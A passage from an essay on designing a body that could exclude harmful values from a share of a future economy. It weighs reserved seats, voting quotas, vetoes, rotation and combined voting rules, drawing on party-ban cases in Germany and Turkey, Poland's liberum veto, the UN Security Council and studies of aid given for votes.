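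Lijphart came to prefer what he calls self-determination, in which groups form their own parties and win seats in proportional elections. Minority Rights Group (2006) likewise advises that no electoral system should force people into predetermined identities. The one real drawback he saw is that minorities can't have more seats than their numbers justify. *Minority Over-representation through Seat-cap Imposition and Regressive Representation* suggests ways around this, such as capping the number of seats any one party can hold. But a cap, too, rewards large groups for splitting. If no party could have more than five of 15 seats, a party with 60 percent of the vote would get five seats, but nine if it split into three equal parties.

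Awarding seats by petition would be another way to avoid a list. Any tradition with 80 million signatures, 1 percent of humanity, could have a seat, and each person could sign only once. A group that split into three to get three seats would need 240 million signatures, so it would gain nothing by splitting. The tradition in case A could get up to four seats out of a maximum of about a hundred, but all the small faiths would have to combine or go without. A controller could also buy signatures. A billion dollars would be enough to offer 80 million people $12.50 each, and many of them would sign without asking what the petition was for.

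The founders could instead make seats provisional, with a review every ten years. If the seats lapse when a review ends in deadlock, the controller can remove a tradition by blocking the renewal. If they continue after a deadlock, Lebanon's experience suggests they will become permanent.

A better idea is to give people a seat whenever somebody proposes to exclude their values. They would hold it for that case only, much as a state before the International Court of Justice can appoint a judge. Nobody would have to write a list of traditions or decide in advance who is respectable, so most of the circularity would go away. People with cruel values would get a seat too, but on a body with 15 regular members this would have little effect, because blocking a ruling would still take six votes and they would have only one.

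The accused could have a right to speak and question witnesses but no vote. That would preserve the benefits of better communication and first-hand knowledge in Mansbridge's argument, since neither depends on voting. But it would do less than a vote to convince followers of a despised faith that the body was theirs too.

### Fifteen spokespeople and the two cases

Suppose the body consists of 15 spokespeople for different traditions, with one vote each, and the tradition in case A is among them. It needs five allies to avoid exclusion. The others have a good reason to help, since any of them could be next, so they would be less indifferent than most of humanity. But if an excluded tradition's resources go to the rest, every other spokesperson's followers gain from excluding it, and the controller can point this out without bribing anybody. The rules should therefore prevent members' traditions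 from inheriting an excluded tradition's share. Some of the 15 may also regard the tradition as heresy and would vote to exclude it even if their followers gained nothing.

A tradition without a guaranteed seat is probably worse off than it would be if the body were chosen at random, since a random body would at least include a few of its followers by chance.

In case B the controller needs six votes. Spokespeople for a minority that has been persecuted for its own rites may vote against every exclusion because they fear setting a precedent. Others may side with the controller because they sincerely believe that only living creatures have souls and that no program can suffer. The controller could get the remaining votes by inventing traditions. Reserved seats thus tend to help both the harmless tradition and the cruel controller, because they fill the body with people who are wary of exclusion.

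The controller's victims have no tradition, so they would get no seat. The founders could reserve one for them, but the controller makes these minds and could train them to tell the body that they are happy.

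## Supermajority and veto rules

Whoever gets the seats, the founders also have to decide how many votes an exclusion ruling needs. They could require a bare majority, two thirds, or nine tenths, or let any one member veto a ruling. People who fear majorities usually want a higher threshold. A higher threshold protects the harmless tradition in case A, but it also protects the cruel controller in case B.

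### Why a ruling might need wide agreement

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the classic argument for high quotas in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine someone choosing a voting rule before she knows which side she will be on in later votes. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, available on Econlib, describes two kinds of cost for her to weigh. External costs are the harm she expects from decisions others make against her wishes. They fall as the quota rises and reach zero at unanimity, because she can then block anything that would hurt her. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the quota, and steeply near unanimity, where each voter can hold out for a large reward. She should choose the quota that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

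Her choice depends on what the group is deciding. For much of what governments do, she will accept being outvoted now and then because unanimity would take too much effort. But if the group can restrict rights that people already have, a single defeat might ruin her. Buchanan and Tullock think she will then want near-unanimity, even if few decisions pass. They mention towns where a landowner may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours to change the permitted use of a plot.

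An exclusion ruling is an extreme case of this kind because it may be permanent, while a body that fails to exclude a value this year can try again next year.

Unanimity can protect everyone affected by a dispute among neighbours, but not everyone affected by this body's decisions. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter, Buchanan and Tullock argue that only unanimity removes external costs completely, and that the effort of deciding is the only good reason to accept a weaker rule. Their argument holds only for costs that fall on voters. The minds that the controller torments in case B have no vote, so unanimity doesn't protect them.

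A unanimity rule might even make cruelty profitable for the controller. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a factory whose smoke dirties nearby houses. The homeowners can get everyone to agree to cleaner equipment if they pay taxes that compensate the factory for installing it. By the same logic, the body would have to pay the controller to stop tormenting minds, and other people would soon discover that they could make money by threatening to start.

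### Majority rule and the cost of each mistake

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked which quota would let a typical committee member get her way most often. She loses when a proposal she wants fails or one she opposes passes. Rae concluded that losses are least frequent under simple majority rule if every member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, and both kinds of loss are equally bad. In *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969), Michael Taylor proved that no other quota does as well, and the result became known as the Rae-Taylor theorem.

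Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, use a group of nine to show why members get their way more often under majority rule than under a two-thirds rule. A majority requires five votes and two-thirds requires six, so the results differ only when exactly five people vote yes. In that case, five people get their way under majority rule and four under the two-thirds rule. If all nine vote as if tossing coins, this happens about a quarter of the time, and each member gets her way 63.7 percent of the time under majority rule and 60.9 percent under the two-thirds rule.

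That difference is small, but votes don't have to resemble coin tosses. If every proposal had five supporters, and the members took turns being in the minority, the two-thirds rule would reject every proposal and each member would lose five times out of nine. They would all do better if the body did the opposite of what the rule decided. Nakada and colleagues require a good voting rule to avoid this for any pattern of opinion. They show that when the number of members is odd, simple majority is the only rule that meets this requirement and treats all members alike.

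All this assumes that the two kinds of loss are equally bad. Rae noted that a conservative would probably mind unwanted change more than unwanted stability, and anyone who thinks exclusion may be permanent has a similar reason to treat the two losses differently. Suppose it is w times as bad to have an exclusion imposed on you as to see one you wanted fail. Passing the ruling harms everyone who voted no, and rejecting it harms everyone who voted yes. To minimize total harm, the ruling should pass only if yes-voters outnumber no-voters by more than w to one, which is a quota of w/(1+w). The right quota is then two thirds if w is 2 and nine tenths if w is 9.

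This extension of Rae's argument is an inference, but it gives the founders a better basis for debating the quota than how respectable a fraction sounds. It still includes only the members' own losses. If the suffering minds in case B were counted too, refusing to exclude could easily be the worse mistake, because a later vote can end the cruelty but can't undo what the minds have already suffered. The right quota could then be below one half.

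The founders could also agree on a quota for bad reasons. Nakada and colleagues describe a dispute over an amendment in which supporters and opponents both believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side. Both sides therefore welcome a two-thirds rule, although at least one must be wrong. Strict and tolerant delegates at a founding conference could likewise adopt a quota unanimously because each side expects to win.

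### Whom a veto protects

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg distrusts supermajority rules even as a protection for minorities. In *Counting the Many*, she describes the failure of the Equal Rights Amendment to the American constitution in 1982. Congress had approved it by well over two thirds and 35 states had ratified it, but it needed 38. Seven more votes in three state senates would have been enough. In 2005, voters in British Columbia voted on a new electoral system proposed by a citizens' assembly. It won a majority in 77 of 79 districts and 57.7 percent of the total vote, but the government required 60 percent. Opponents of civil rights laws tried to block them with the filibuster, which lets a minority of US senators prevent a vote.

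In *Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism* (2014), a chapter of the same book, Schwartzberg complains that high voting thresholds favour one answer, usually the existing one, and that the choice of threshold is arbitrary. She adds that a minority that can block decisions is at least as likely to be powerful as vulnerable. *When Should the Majority Rule?* gives a historical reason to expect this. Rules that restrain majorities often date from the end of an oligarchy or dictatorship, when the outgoing rulers want protection from elected majorities. Similarly, the founders of a body on exclusions could easily face a controller who offers to give up some power in return for a veto.

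One of Schwartzberg's own examples shows why people still want high quotas. In 2008, 52.3 percent of Californian voters took away the right of same-sex couples to marry, and a quota of 55 percent would have stopped them. She would rather protect minorities through public deliberation and compulsory delays, followed by a majority vote. Posner objects in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many* that delays and repeated votes also favour the status quo. They do, but a controller has to keep its captured majority together for longer to get past a delay, whereas under a high quota it can block decisions with a minority.

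Schwartzberg accepts that a bias towards one answer can be justified in a few settings, such as juries, and an exclusion ruling is quite like a conviction. So her criticism has little force in case A, where the tradition keeps its share under the status quo and the powerful party wants to change that. It has full force in case B, because the minority that a high quota protects is the most powerful party in the world.

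### How many captured votes are enough

Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, state that if a committee has n members and a proposal needs k votes to pass, n − k + 1 members can block it. Each vote that the founders add to the number needed to pass a ruling therefore reduces the number needed to block it by one. On a body of 15, a majority rule requires eight votes to pass a ruling and eight to block it, a two-thirds rule requires ten and six, and unanimity requires 15 and one.

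A controller usually needs to capture fewer votes than this, because some uncaptured members already agree with the controller. Let c be the captured share of all members, p the share of uncaptured members who favour exclusion, and q the quota.

To force a ruling, the captured members all vote yes, and so do the uncaptured members who favour exclusion. Together they are c + (1 − c)p of the whole body. The ruling passes if this is at least q, so the controller needs

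c ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p).

To block a ruling, the captured members all vote no, which leaves (1 − c)p in favour. The ruling fails if this is less than q, so the controller needs

c > 1 − q/p.

Suppose that in case A, 40 percent of uncaptured members would exclude the tradition, because they dislike it or have heard bad things about it. The controller then has to capture 17 percent of the body to force a ruling under majority rule, and 44 percent under a two-thirds rule. In case B, suppose 80 percent would exclude the cruel values and the rest doubt that programs can suffer. The share the controller needs for blocking falls from 37.5 percent under majority rule to 17 percent under a two-thirds rule. The table shows the captured share needed at other quotas and levels of support. (It treats a majority as exactly half.)

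| Quota | To force, if 10% favour exclusion | To force, if 40% favour it | To block, if 80% favour it | To block, if 95% favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 44% | 17% | 37.5% | 47% |
| Two thirds | 63% | 44% | 17% | 30% |
| Three quarters | 72% | 58% | 6% | 21% |
| Nine tenths | 89% | 83% | none needed | 5% |

A nine-tenths quota for excluding a value makes it nearly impossible to force out even a fairly unpopular tradition. But if a fifth of members sincerely doubt that programs can suffer, the body also can't exclude the controller's cruelty to programs, even if the controller has captured no votes.

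The formulas measure p among uncaptured members, so they suit a controller that captures members without regard to their opinions. A controller that can choose its targets needs to capture fewer members. If 40 percent of the whole body favours exclusion at the start and the quota is two thirds, it has to turn only about another 27 percent to pass an exclusion. In case B, where 80 percent favour exclusion at the start, it has to turn only a little over 13 percent to block one. Raising the quota still makes an exclusion harder to force through and easier to block. Requiring the separate approval of several chambers would generally do the same.

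If both attacks are equally likely and equally bad, the founders should choose the quota that makes them equally difficult. With 40 percent support for exclusion in case A and 80 percent in case B, that quota is 57 percent, and the controller needs to capture about 29 percent of the body for either attack. Any other quota would make one of the attacks easier. In general, under the best quota the controller must capture d/(1 + d) of the body, where d is the difference between the two levels of support (0.4 here). If members were better at telling cruel values from harmless ones, so that 95 percent would exclude the former and only 5 percent the latter, d would be 0.9 and the controller would need 47 percent.

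The quality of the uncaptured members limits how much protection the body can offer, and the quota only divides that protection between the two cases. Founders who can't agree on a quota might do better to argue about who should sit on the body. They won't know the levels of support in advance, though, and a controller that is good at persuasion could change those levels.

### Reversing the default

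These results assume the usual default, which is that values keep their share. If values got no share until the body approved them, a high quota would have the opposite effect.

Suppose the same members vote on whether to approve values instead of whether to exclude them, and everyone who would have voted against an exclusion votes for approval. In case A, 60 percent of uncaptured members support the tradition. Under majority rule, the controller must capture 17 percent of the body to keep the tradition out, as before. Under a two-thirds rule, it doesn't need to capture anyone, because 60 percent isn't enough for approval. In case B, 20 percent of uncaptured members would approve the controller's values. To get those values approved, the controller must capture 37.5 percent of the body under majority rule and 58 percent under a two-thirds rule. The two-thirds rule makes it hard to admit cruelty,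 but also anything else that is unpopular.

With a simple majority, the default outcome hardly matters except in a tie. As the required majority rises, whoever sets the default gains more power, even without casting a vote.

The founders could use a different default for each kind of activity. Traditions that people already follow could keep their share unless two thirds of the body voted to exclude them, while anyone who wanted to create large numbers of new minds would first need two-thirds approval. A high quota would then work against the controller in both cases. But the founders would need to define "already", and the controller could create a billion minds the week before the rule took effect.

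A successful ruling also sets a new default. If excluding a tradition and readmitting it each take a two-thirds vote, a little over a third of the members can keep it out long after the rest regret the decision. The body could instead let a ruling stand only while two thirds still support it. This would make it easier to readmit a wrongly excluded tradition, but a cruel controller that lost the first vote could wait until it had captured enough members and then demand another vote.

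### Courts that ban parties

Courts that can ban political parties are probably the closest existing equivalent to a body that excludes values. They hear evidence about a party's aims and decide whether it may keep pursuing them as an organisation. The stakes are lower, since members of a banned party keep their property and their votes, but the accused party is often unpopular and the accuser is often the government.

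Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has banned only two parties, a neo-Nazi one in 1952 and the Communists in 1956. In early 2001 the government and both houses of parliament asked the court to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), which they described as racist, antisemitic and close to National Socialism. The NPD had about 6,500 members and won 0.4 percent of the vote in the 2002 federal election.

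The Federal Constitutional Court's *Discontinuation of proceedings regarding the prohibition of the National Democratic Party* (2003) describes how the case collapsed. In January 2002 the judges learned that a party official whose statements the applications had quoted several times was an informant for a state intelligence service. According to the applicants, informants made up less than 15 percent of the party's leadership on each of three sample dates, with one or two in the average regional leadership. The federal government kept informants, paid or unpaid, in the leadership even after it had applied for the ban.

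Statewatch's *Racism and Facism; Germany; Informant scandal halts NPD ban* reports that the government eventually admitted at least one in seven of the NPD's leaders had worked for the secret services at some point. The NPD claimed that the informants had orders to stir up racial hatred and recruit violent neo-Nazis. According to The Irish Times' *Court blocks ban on NPD 'neo-Nazis'*, Otto Schily, the interior minister, denied this and insisted that his case would have stood up without the informants' evidence.

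The NPD asked the court to stop the proceedings, and seven judges voted. Three thought that a party can't defend itself properly if some of its leaders also owe loyalty to the state that is prosecuting it, whether or not they reveal the party's legal strategy. They also objected that the applications relied heavily on informants' statements without identifying them as such. The other four saw no sign that the state had steered the party. They wanted to hear the evidence in public and establish what the informants had done.

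A four-to-three vote to continue the case was not enough. The court is divided into two senates of eight judges each, and German law requires six votes in the senate hearing the case for any decision that disadvantages the accused party. Refusing to stop the case was such a decision. If the law had instead required six votes to stop a case, this one would have continued. The requirement stays at six even if a seat is empty or a judge is absent, so two dissenters out of seven would have been enough to stop the case. A controller in case B could exploit a similar rule by delaying an appointment or keeping a few members from attending.

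The German case also suggests how a controller could force a ruling without capturing many members of the body. In case A, the controller could place its own people among the leaders of the harmless tradition, have them preach cruelty, and then quote them as evidence, though nobody showed that this had happened in Germany. A rule that any infiltration ends the case, which is roughly what the three judges wanted, would be dangerous in case B, because a cruel group could arrange for an informant to join its leadership and then complain about him. The four judges' approach of finding out what the informants did seems better, provided the investigators don't depend on the controller.

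The court stopped the case against the NPD but allowed new applications even without new facts, and the upper house tried again in 2013. In the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Kein Verbot der NPD* (2017), the judges called a party ban a democratic state's sharpest weapon against its organised enemies, and a double-edged one. They found the party's aims unconstitutional but refused to ban it because nothing suggested that it could achieve them.

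That is a sensible test for a party that wants to take over a country, and it would protect the tradition in case A from wild claims about its ambitions. But it would be a poor test for cruelty, because a group with a tiny share of the future could torment an enormous number of minds with no prospect of taking over anything.

In 2008 Turkey's Constitutional Court came much closer to a ban. The chief prosecutor had asked it to close the ruling Justice and Development Party (AKP), which he accused of undermining the secular state. The party had won nearly 47 percent of the vote a year earlier. Six of the eleven judges voted to close it, which would have been enough under majority rule, but a closure needed seven votes. The court cut the party's state funding instead.

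In December 2009 the same court voted unanimously to close the Democratic Society Party, the main Kurdish party, which prosecutors accused of links to the armed Kurdistan Workers' Party. As Schwartzberg would expect, the quota that had saved a powerful party with several sympathetic judges did not protect the party of an unpopular minority. The comparison is imperfect, because the accusations against the Kurdish party were also more serious. The tradition in case A could likewise be excluded if none of the members sympathised with it.

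A 2010 referendum in Turkey raised the majority that the Constitutional Court needs to close a political party to two thirds. It also enlarged the court from 11 judges to 17 and let the president appoint most of them. A higher threshold is less reassuring if the government can fill new seats at the same time.

### Poland's single-member veto

The parliament of Poland-Lithuania, the Sejm, required near-unanimity for more than a century. Under a custom known as the liberum veto, any deputy could end a session by objecting, and everything the session had already agreed lapsed. Władysław Siciński was the first to do this, in 1652, when he refused to let a session run past its time limit. Historians generally believe he was acting for a Lithuanian magnate, Janusz Radziwiłł.

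Between 1573 and 1763 the Sejm met about 150 times, and roughly a third of its sessions passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. In the last thirty years of that period, under Augustus III, only the session of 1736 passed any laws. In some of the others, opponents didn't need the veto because they talked until time ran out.

Neighbouring powers noticed that a single deputy could block a Polish reform. In 1744 a deputy named Józef Wilczewski produced gold in the chamber and said it was a Prussian bribe. In 1764 Prussia and Russia agreed by treaty to preserve Poland's constitution, including the veto, presumably because they didn't think it made Poland stronger. Foreign money doesn't explain every broken session, since Polish magnates also used the veto in their own feuds. But the example shows how cheaply a rich outsider could block a body of this kind in case B.

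The veto didn't stop foreign powers from forcing a decision on Poland, though it should at least have made that very hard. In 1773 Russia, Prussia and Austria wanted the Sejm to approve their seizure of almost a third of the country. Their supporters convened the session as a "confederation", an old emergency form that allowed decisions by majority vote, without the veto. Under pressure from foreign troops, the deputies approved the seizure. Reformers used the same form to abolish the veto in 1791, but Russia invaded a year later, and by 1795 the three powers had divided up the rest of the country.

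The most worrying problem for the tradition in case A is that a veto gives it no protection if the body has an emergency procedure without one and the controller can decide what counts as an emergency.

### Vetoes for a few powerful members

The UN Security Council gives a veto to five of its 15 members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A binding resolution needs nine votes and no vote against it from any of the five, though they may abstain. They have used the veto roughly 300 times since 1946, often to protect themselves or an ally. On 25 February 2022, the day after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion, with 11 members voting in favour and three abstaining.

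Unlike Polish deputies, the five permanent members are difficult to bribe, because an outsider would have to win over the government of a major power. But the leading AI companies are American and Chinese, so if the founders copied the Security Council, the controller might have a veto from the first day. In case B, it could then torment as many minds as it liked, even if the other 14 members condemned it.

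In case A, a veto would help the tradition only if one of the five governments cared about it. If the controller were one of the five, the tradition would need the support of one of the other four, or of any seven members, since seven could keep a resolution below nine votes.

The UN Charter contains a partial remedy. When the Council tries to settle a dispute peacefully, a member that is a party to the dispute must abstain. This requirement doesn't cover enforcement measures, and the Council has seldom applied it in recent decades. A body on exclusions could have a stricter rule, under which nobody could vote on their own values. In case B, this would stop a controller from using its own seat, but not from using members it had secretly captured. It could still block the ruling if it had captured enough members, or just one if each member had a veto.

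Since 2022, the General Assembly has met to debate the matter whenever a permanent member casts a veto. The member can explain its vote, but the veto stands. Abolishing the veto would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members.

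## Rotation and fixed terms

The five countries with a veto sit on the Security Council permanently, but the other ten members leave after two years and can't stand again immediately. The founders of a body on exclusions could limit every seat this way. Anyone trying to control the body would need as many votes as with permanent seats, but would have to keep winning them from new people.

If members serve for life, a controller that has spent six years befriending ten of the 15 can use their votes at any time afterward. If they leave after six years, it has to start over with new members. A ban on reappointment also affects how members vote while they hold their seats, because they can't win a second term by pleasing whoever decides on reappointment.

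### Short terms in Athens and Strasbourg

In classical Athens, most officials served for a year and couldn't hold the same post again. A citizen could sit on the Council of 500, which prepared the Assembly's business, at most twice in his life, and a different member presided each day. But Athenians could re-elect their generals, presumably because military experience was too valuable to lose. Pericles was a general almost every year from 443 BC until his death in 429, and nobody had more influence over the city. Other men led the Assembly by their speeches without holding any office. Short terms prevented anyone from building up power on the Council, but people could still gain it elsewhere.

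The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg offers better evidence, because its rule on terms changed while judges were sitting. Each member state has one judge, who takes part in cases against that state. Until 2010 judges served six-year terms and could seek another, but since then they have served a single nine-year term. Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues (2022), in *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication*, report that the change applied at once to judges already on the court, who then favoured their own states less. Since the same judges were voting before and after, the states can't have produced the difference by choosing more independent ones.

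Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023) found in *Judicial independence and impartiality* that, after the change, judges also added more separate opinions to the court's judgments. More of these opinions criticised the judge's own state, and fewer defended it.

*Shaping the Bench*, a study of reappointments to the Court of Justice of the European Union, disputes the belief that renewable terms weaken independence. It finds that governments usually keep their judges, partly because they value those whom other judges have trusted with influential positions. But governments do drop some judges over ideology, even though the court votes in secret. These findings are hardly reassuring for a body that excludes values, because a controller with a say in reappointments could keep the members who were both friendly and influential.

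Members limited to a single term can still be influenced by the hope of a job afterwards. Larsson and colleagues point out that judges who don't retire will need other work, and that their home state's support is often crucial for getting it. A former member of this body might be looking for work in an economy where AI does nearly everything and the controller owns most of the AI. The founders could give members a generous pension for life and forbid them to accept anything from the controller afterwards. They could also examine each member's conduct at the end of the term, as the Athenians did with their officials, because a member who can't serve again otherwise has little to lose by voting badly.

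### What a temporary seat is worth

A member who owes nobody a favour can still do favours for money. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, looked for signs of this by comparing the aid each developing country received while on the Council with the aid it received in other years. They used data on American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001. On average, a seat raised a country's American aid by 59 percent and its UN aid by 8 percent, though the increase in UN aid was not statistically significant.

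The timing of American aid makes two innocent explanations unlikely: that membership drew attention to a poor country's needs, and that a country won a seat because it was becoming more important anyway. Aid rose in the election year, not the year before, was highest in the second year of the term and fell back almost as soon as the country left. The fall in aid can't have made the country leave, because the rules force every temporary member out after two years.

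Kuziemko and Werker also sorted the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. In the quietest third of years, members got essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest third, their American aid rose by nearly 170 percent and their UN aid by 53 percent. Governments campaign for seats years ahead and can't know which crises will arise, so the aid most likely rose because members' votes had become more valuable. Among the UN's agencies, the increase was clearest at UNICEF, whose directors had all been American.

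The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Kuziemko and Werker counted a year without American aid as a year with one dollar of aid, so a country that went from nothing to a modest grant shows a huge percentage increase. When they left out the years without aid, the rise in the busiest years was about 40 percent.

International lenders also seem to favour temporary members. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) studied 197 countries between 1951 and 2004 and found that temporary members were more likely to take part in International Monetary Fund (IMF) lending programmes. It also found some evidence that the IMF set them fewer conditions. *Development aid and international politics* (2009), by the same researchers, found that temporary members got more World Bank projects, though not larger loans.

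None of this proves that money changed a vote, because, as Kuziemko and Werker admit, nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid. Governments also tend to know the result beforehand and drop proposals that would fail, as happened with the 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018) came closer to proof by using the votes themselves, from 1960 to 2015. America's allies got more direct aid when they voted with the United States, and less friendly countries that did so got IMF loans. Temporary members that voted against the United States got neither. Some of those who agreed may have meant to vote that way anyway, but later members could still see which votes were followed by aid or loans.

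The studies don't compare temporary members with permanent ones, so they don't show whether rotation makes a vote cheaper to buy. But they suggest that a buyer who knows the schedule uses it. The General Assembly now elects the temporary members about half a year before they take their seats, and many candidates announce themselves long before that. A body on exclusions could give much less notice, most easily by choosing each panel by lot. Once the panel was sitting, though, the controller would know whom to approach and would have plenty of time to do so in a two-year term.

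### Fifty chances to capture a panel

Rotation shortens the life of a captured panel, but it also gives the controller more panels to try to capture. Suppose the controller has a 2 percent chance of capturing each new panel, independently of the rest. This figure is invented, because nobody knows the real one. The chance of capturing at least one of n panels is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 64 percent for 50 panels. If each panel serves for three years, 50 panels span 150 years, which is very short compared with how long people might live among the stars.

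When no later panel can undo an exclusion, one captured panel is enough to ruin the tradition in case A. To keep the risk over 50 panels below 1 percent, the founders would have to reduce each panel's chance of being captured to about 1 in 5,000. Longer terms would mean fewer panels, but would also give outsiders more time to capture each one.

The founders could instead require three successive panels to confirm a ruling. If the panels are independent, the chance that the controller captures all three is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. Over 50 panels, the chance that it captures three in a row at some point is about 1 in 2,700.

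That multiplication is valid only if capturing one panel doesn't make the next easier to capture. In practice it often would. The same official might appoint all three panels, or the same AI system might translate for them. The staff would probably stay as members came and went. Larsson and colleagues think it plausible that single terms increase the influence of a court's staff, though they know of no study that tests this. Members might also overlap. The Strasbourg court replaces only a few judges each year, so that new ones sit with experienced colleagues. This preserves knowledge, but if the body did the same, most of a captured panel would still be there a year later. Even a panel of entirely new members might defer to its predecessor's ruling instead of looking at the evidence again.

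Suppose the controller has a 1 percent chance of finding a method that works on all three panels, such as control of the staff, and that separate attempts raise its total chance of capturing each panel to 2 percent. Its chance of capturing all three is then about 1 percent, more than a thousand times what it would be if the panels were independent. The table compares panels that share this weakness with independent panels. It assumes that uncaptured panels decide correctly and that a captured panel can either force or block a decision.

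| Panels that must vote to exclude | Forcing, independent panels | Blocking, independent panels | Forcing, shared weakness | Blocking, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Two out of three | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.03% | 1.03% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Requiring all three panels to agree makes it easier to block a decision, because the controller only has to capture one panel. Requiring two out of three is much better, since the controller then needs two panels either to block a decision or to force one through. But if the panels share a weakness, requiring confirmation cuts the risk of a forced decision only by about half. The founders would gain more by giving each panel different staff, appointers and AI systems than by adding a fourth panel.

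### Rulings that expire

The 64 percent risk is serious because one bad ruling lasts forever. A ruling could instead lapse after ten years unless a new panel renewed it. With the same 2 percent chance of capture each time, the controller would, on average, keep the tradition excluded for about ten of the next 500 years. That is unjust, but much better than a 64 percent chance of permanent exclusion. The tradition's accusers would also have to prove their case again every ten years, so its followers wouldn't have to persuade anyone to reopen it.

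In case B, letting exclusions expire helps the controller. The first honest panel could stop its cruelty for good if exclusions were permanent. If they lapse every ten years, the controller has a 64 percent chance of blocking at least one of the next 50 renewals. Each time it did, its victims would suffer for ten years, and a fast computer could fit a great deal of suffering into that time.

UN sanctions have gone wrong both with and without an end date. The sanctions the Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no end date, so any permanent member could prolong them by vetoing their removal. Most lasted until 2003, long after some members wanted to ease them. The sanctions on people accused of obstructing peace in Mali had an end date. In August 2023, 13 of the 15 members voted to renew them, but Russia vetoed the renewal and they lapsed.

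The body could require fewer votes to renew an exclusion than to impose one. On a panel of 15, for example, it might require ten votes to exclude and eight to renew. The controller in case B would then have to capture eight members, rather than six, to prevent a renewal. But the controller in case A could also keep the tradition out with eight votes, though it would first need ten to exclude it.

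Letting a ruling expire helps less when people have already lost their share. By then, other groups may have spent the excluded tradition's resources or settled its part of space, and they won't want to give anything back. Its followers may have had no money for schools or places of worship, so their children may have grown up with other beliefs, and after several renewals there might be nobody left to claim the share.

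To prevent this, the founders could require the body to hold an excluded share in trust, at least until several panels had renewed the ruling. Part of the income could pay people to preserve the tradition's teachings and argue for it at each renewal. But somebody would have to guard the trust for decades, and if the controller's AI did that, the trust might be empty by the time a panel reversed the exclusion. For cruel values, the body would have to restrict what the income could pay for, so that it didn't fund the preservation of torture methods, for example.

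### Waiting for a friendly panel

A controller that can't capture a panel may be able to wait for one that already agrees with it. In case A, suppose 100 traditions take turns in 15 seats. Each tradition has a seat only 15 percent of the time, and the controller can bring its case when the tradition it wants to exclude has no seat. The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, has a milder form of this problem. Its seven seats rotate among 15 states, so, as Larsson and colleagues note, a state may have no judge there when someone brings a case against it. The body could remove most of the controller's advantage by drawing lots to decide which of the next several panels hears each case.

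Waiting also helps the controller in case B. With a two-thirds quota, blocking a ruling takes six members of a panel of 15 and forcing one takes ten, so the table's assumption that both are equally likely makes the body look safer than it is. If the controller has a 6 percent chance of capturing six members of each panel, and the panels are independent, it has a 17 percent chance of blocking a ruling that needs all three. If two out of three are enough to exclude, its chance is only 1 percent. Honest doubts can also keep an uncaptured panel from voting to exclude the cruel values. If each uncaptured panel has a 90 percent chance of voting to exclude them, all three will do so 73 percent of the time, but at least two will do so 97 percent of the time.

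If each panel served for three years, the controller could continue for years after the first panel had voted against it, and the minds would go on suffering in the meantime. The body could let one panel suspend the creation of new minds until the next had voted, or it could call three panels within the same month. Panels that met so close together would be more likely to share mistaken beliefs, but the delay would be much shorter.

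Finally, the controller could prevent the next panel from sitting. Appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body required consensus, and from 2016 the United States blocked them. As members' terms ended, nobody replaced them, until the body could no longer hear appeals. Zimbabwe had already disabled a southern African tribunal in the same way. Larsson and colleagues suggest keeping judges in office until their successors arrive, as the EU court's statute does. That would keep a panel working, but a controller that had captured the sitting panel could block its successors and keep its own people in office indefinitely.

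## Combining several designs

The founders could combine several designs and let an exclusion ruling pass only if all the resulting bodies approve it, since each design is vulnerable to a different attack. A controller that can choose the experts on a panel can't choose 150 people drawn by lot. Capturing small governments doesn't help it much if votes depend on population, and inventing religions only helps if religions have seats. To force a ruling, the controller would have to succeed at several kinds of capture at once, and skill at bribing presidents may not help much with randomly chosen citizens.

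### Counting the same votes in several ways

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws. A law needs the approval of 55 percent of the states, and those states must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population (Poptcheva and Devaney, 2014). The share of states required rises to 72 percent if the proposal didn't come from the European Commission, which normally drafts EU laws.

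Under the 55 and 65 percent rule, at least 107 of the 193 UN members, representing nearly two thirds of humanity, would have to support an exclusion ruling for it to pass. Far fewer governments could pass one if votes were weighted only by population, and if each government simply had an equal vote, the majority could represent far fewer people. But the combined rule would also let either 87 small states or a few large ones block a ruling.

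The EU tries to prevent a few large states from blocking laws by themselves. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a law that only three states oppose passes however many people they represent. On a world body, India and China could get around this by finding two fairly small partners. Under the EU's Ioannina compromise, which CVCE describes, opponents who have a little over half of what they need to block a law can have the vote postponed while the Council looks for a solution. This would give the tradition in case A time to find allies without giving anyone a veto, but the controller in case B could also use the delay.

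*Binding Triad, Anyone?* (Silva, 1990) describes the "binding triad", a voting system proposed by Richard Hudson, an American journalist who had covered the UN for 20 years. A General Assembly resolution would bind everyone if it won two-thirds majorities by number of states, by population and by financial contribution. Diplomats tried the idea in weekend mock sessions, but no real decision has ever been made this way.

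Like the IMF's votes, the third count would favour a rich controller. The United States pays 22 percent of the UN's regular budget and China about 20 percent, so together they could block any ruling. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) describes a version with three simple majorities and lists as an advantage that countries get more influence if they pay more. If members could choose how much to pay, a controller could get a third of this count by paying half as much as everyone else combined.

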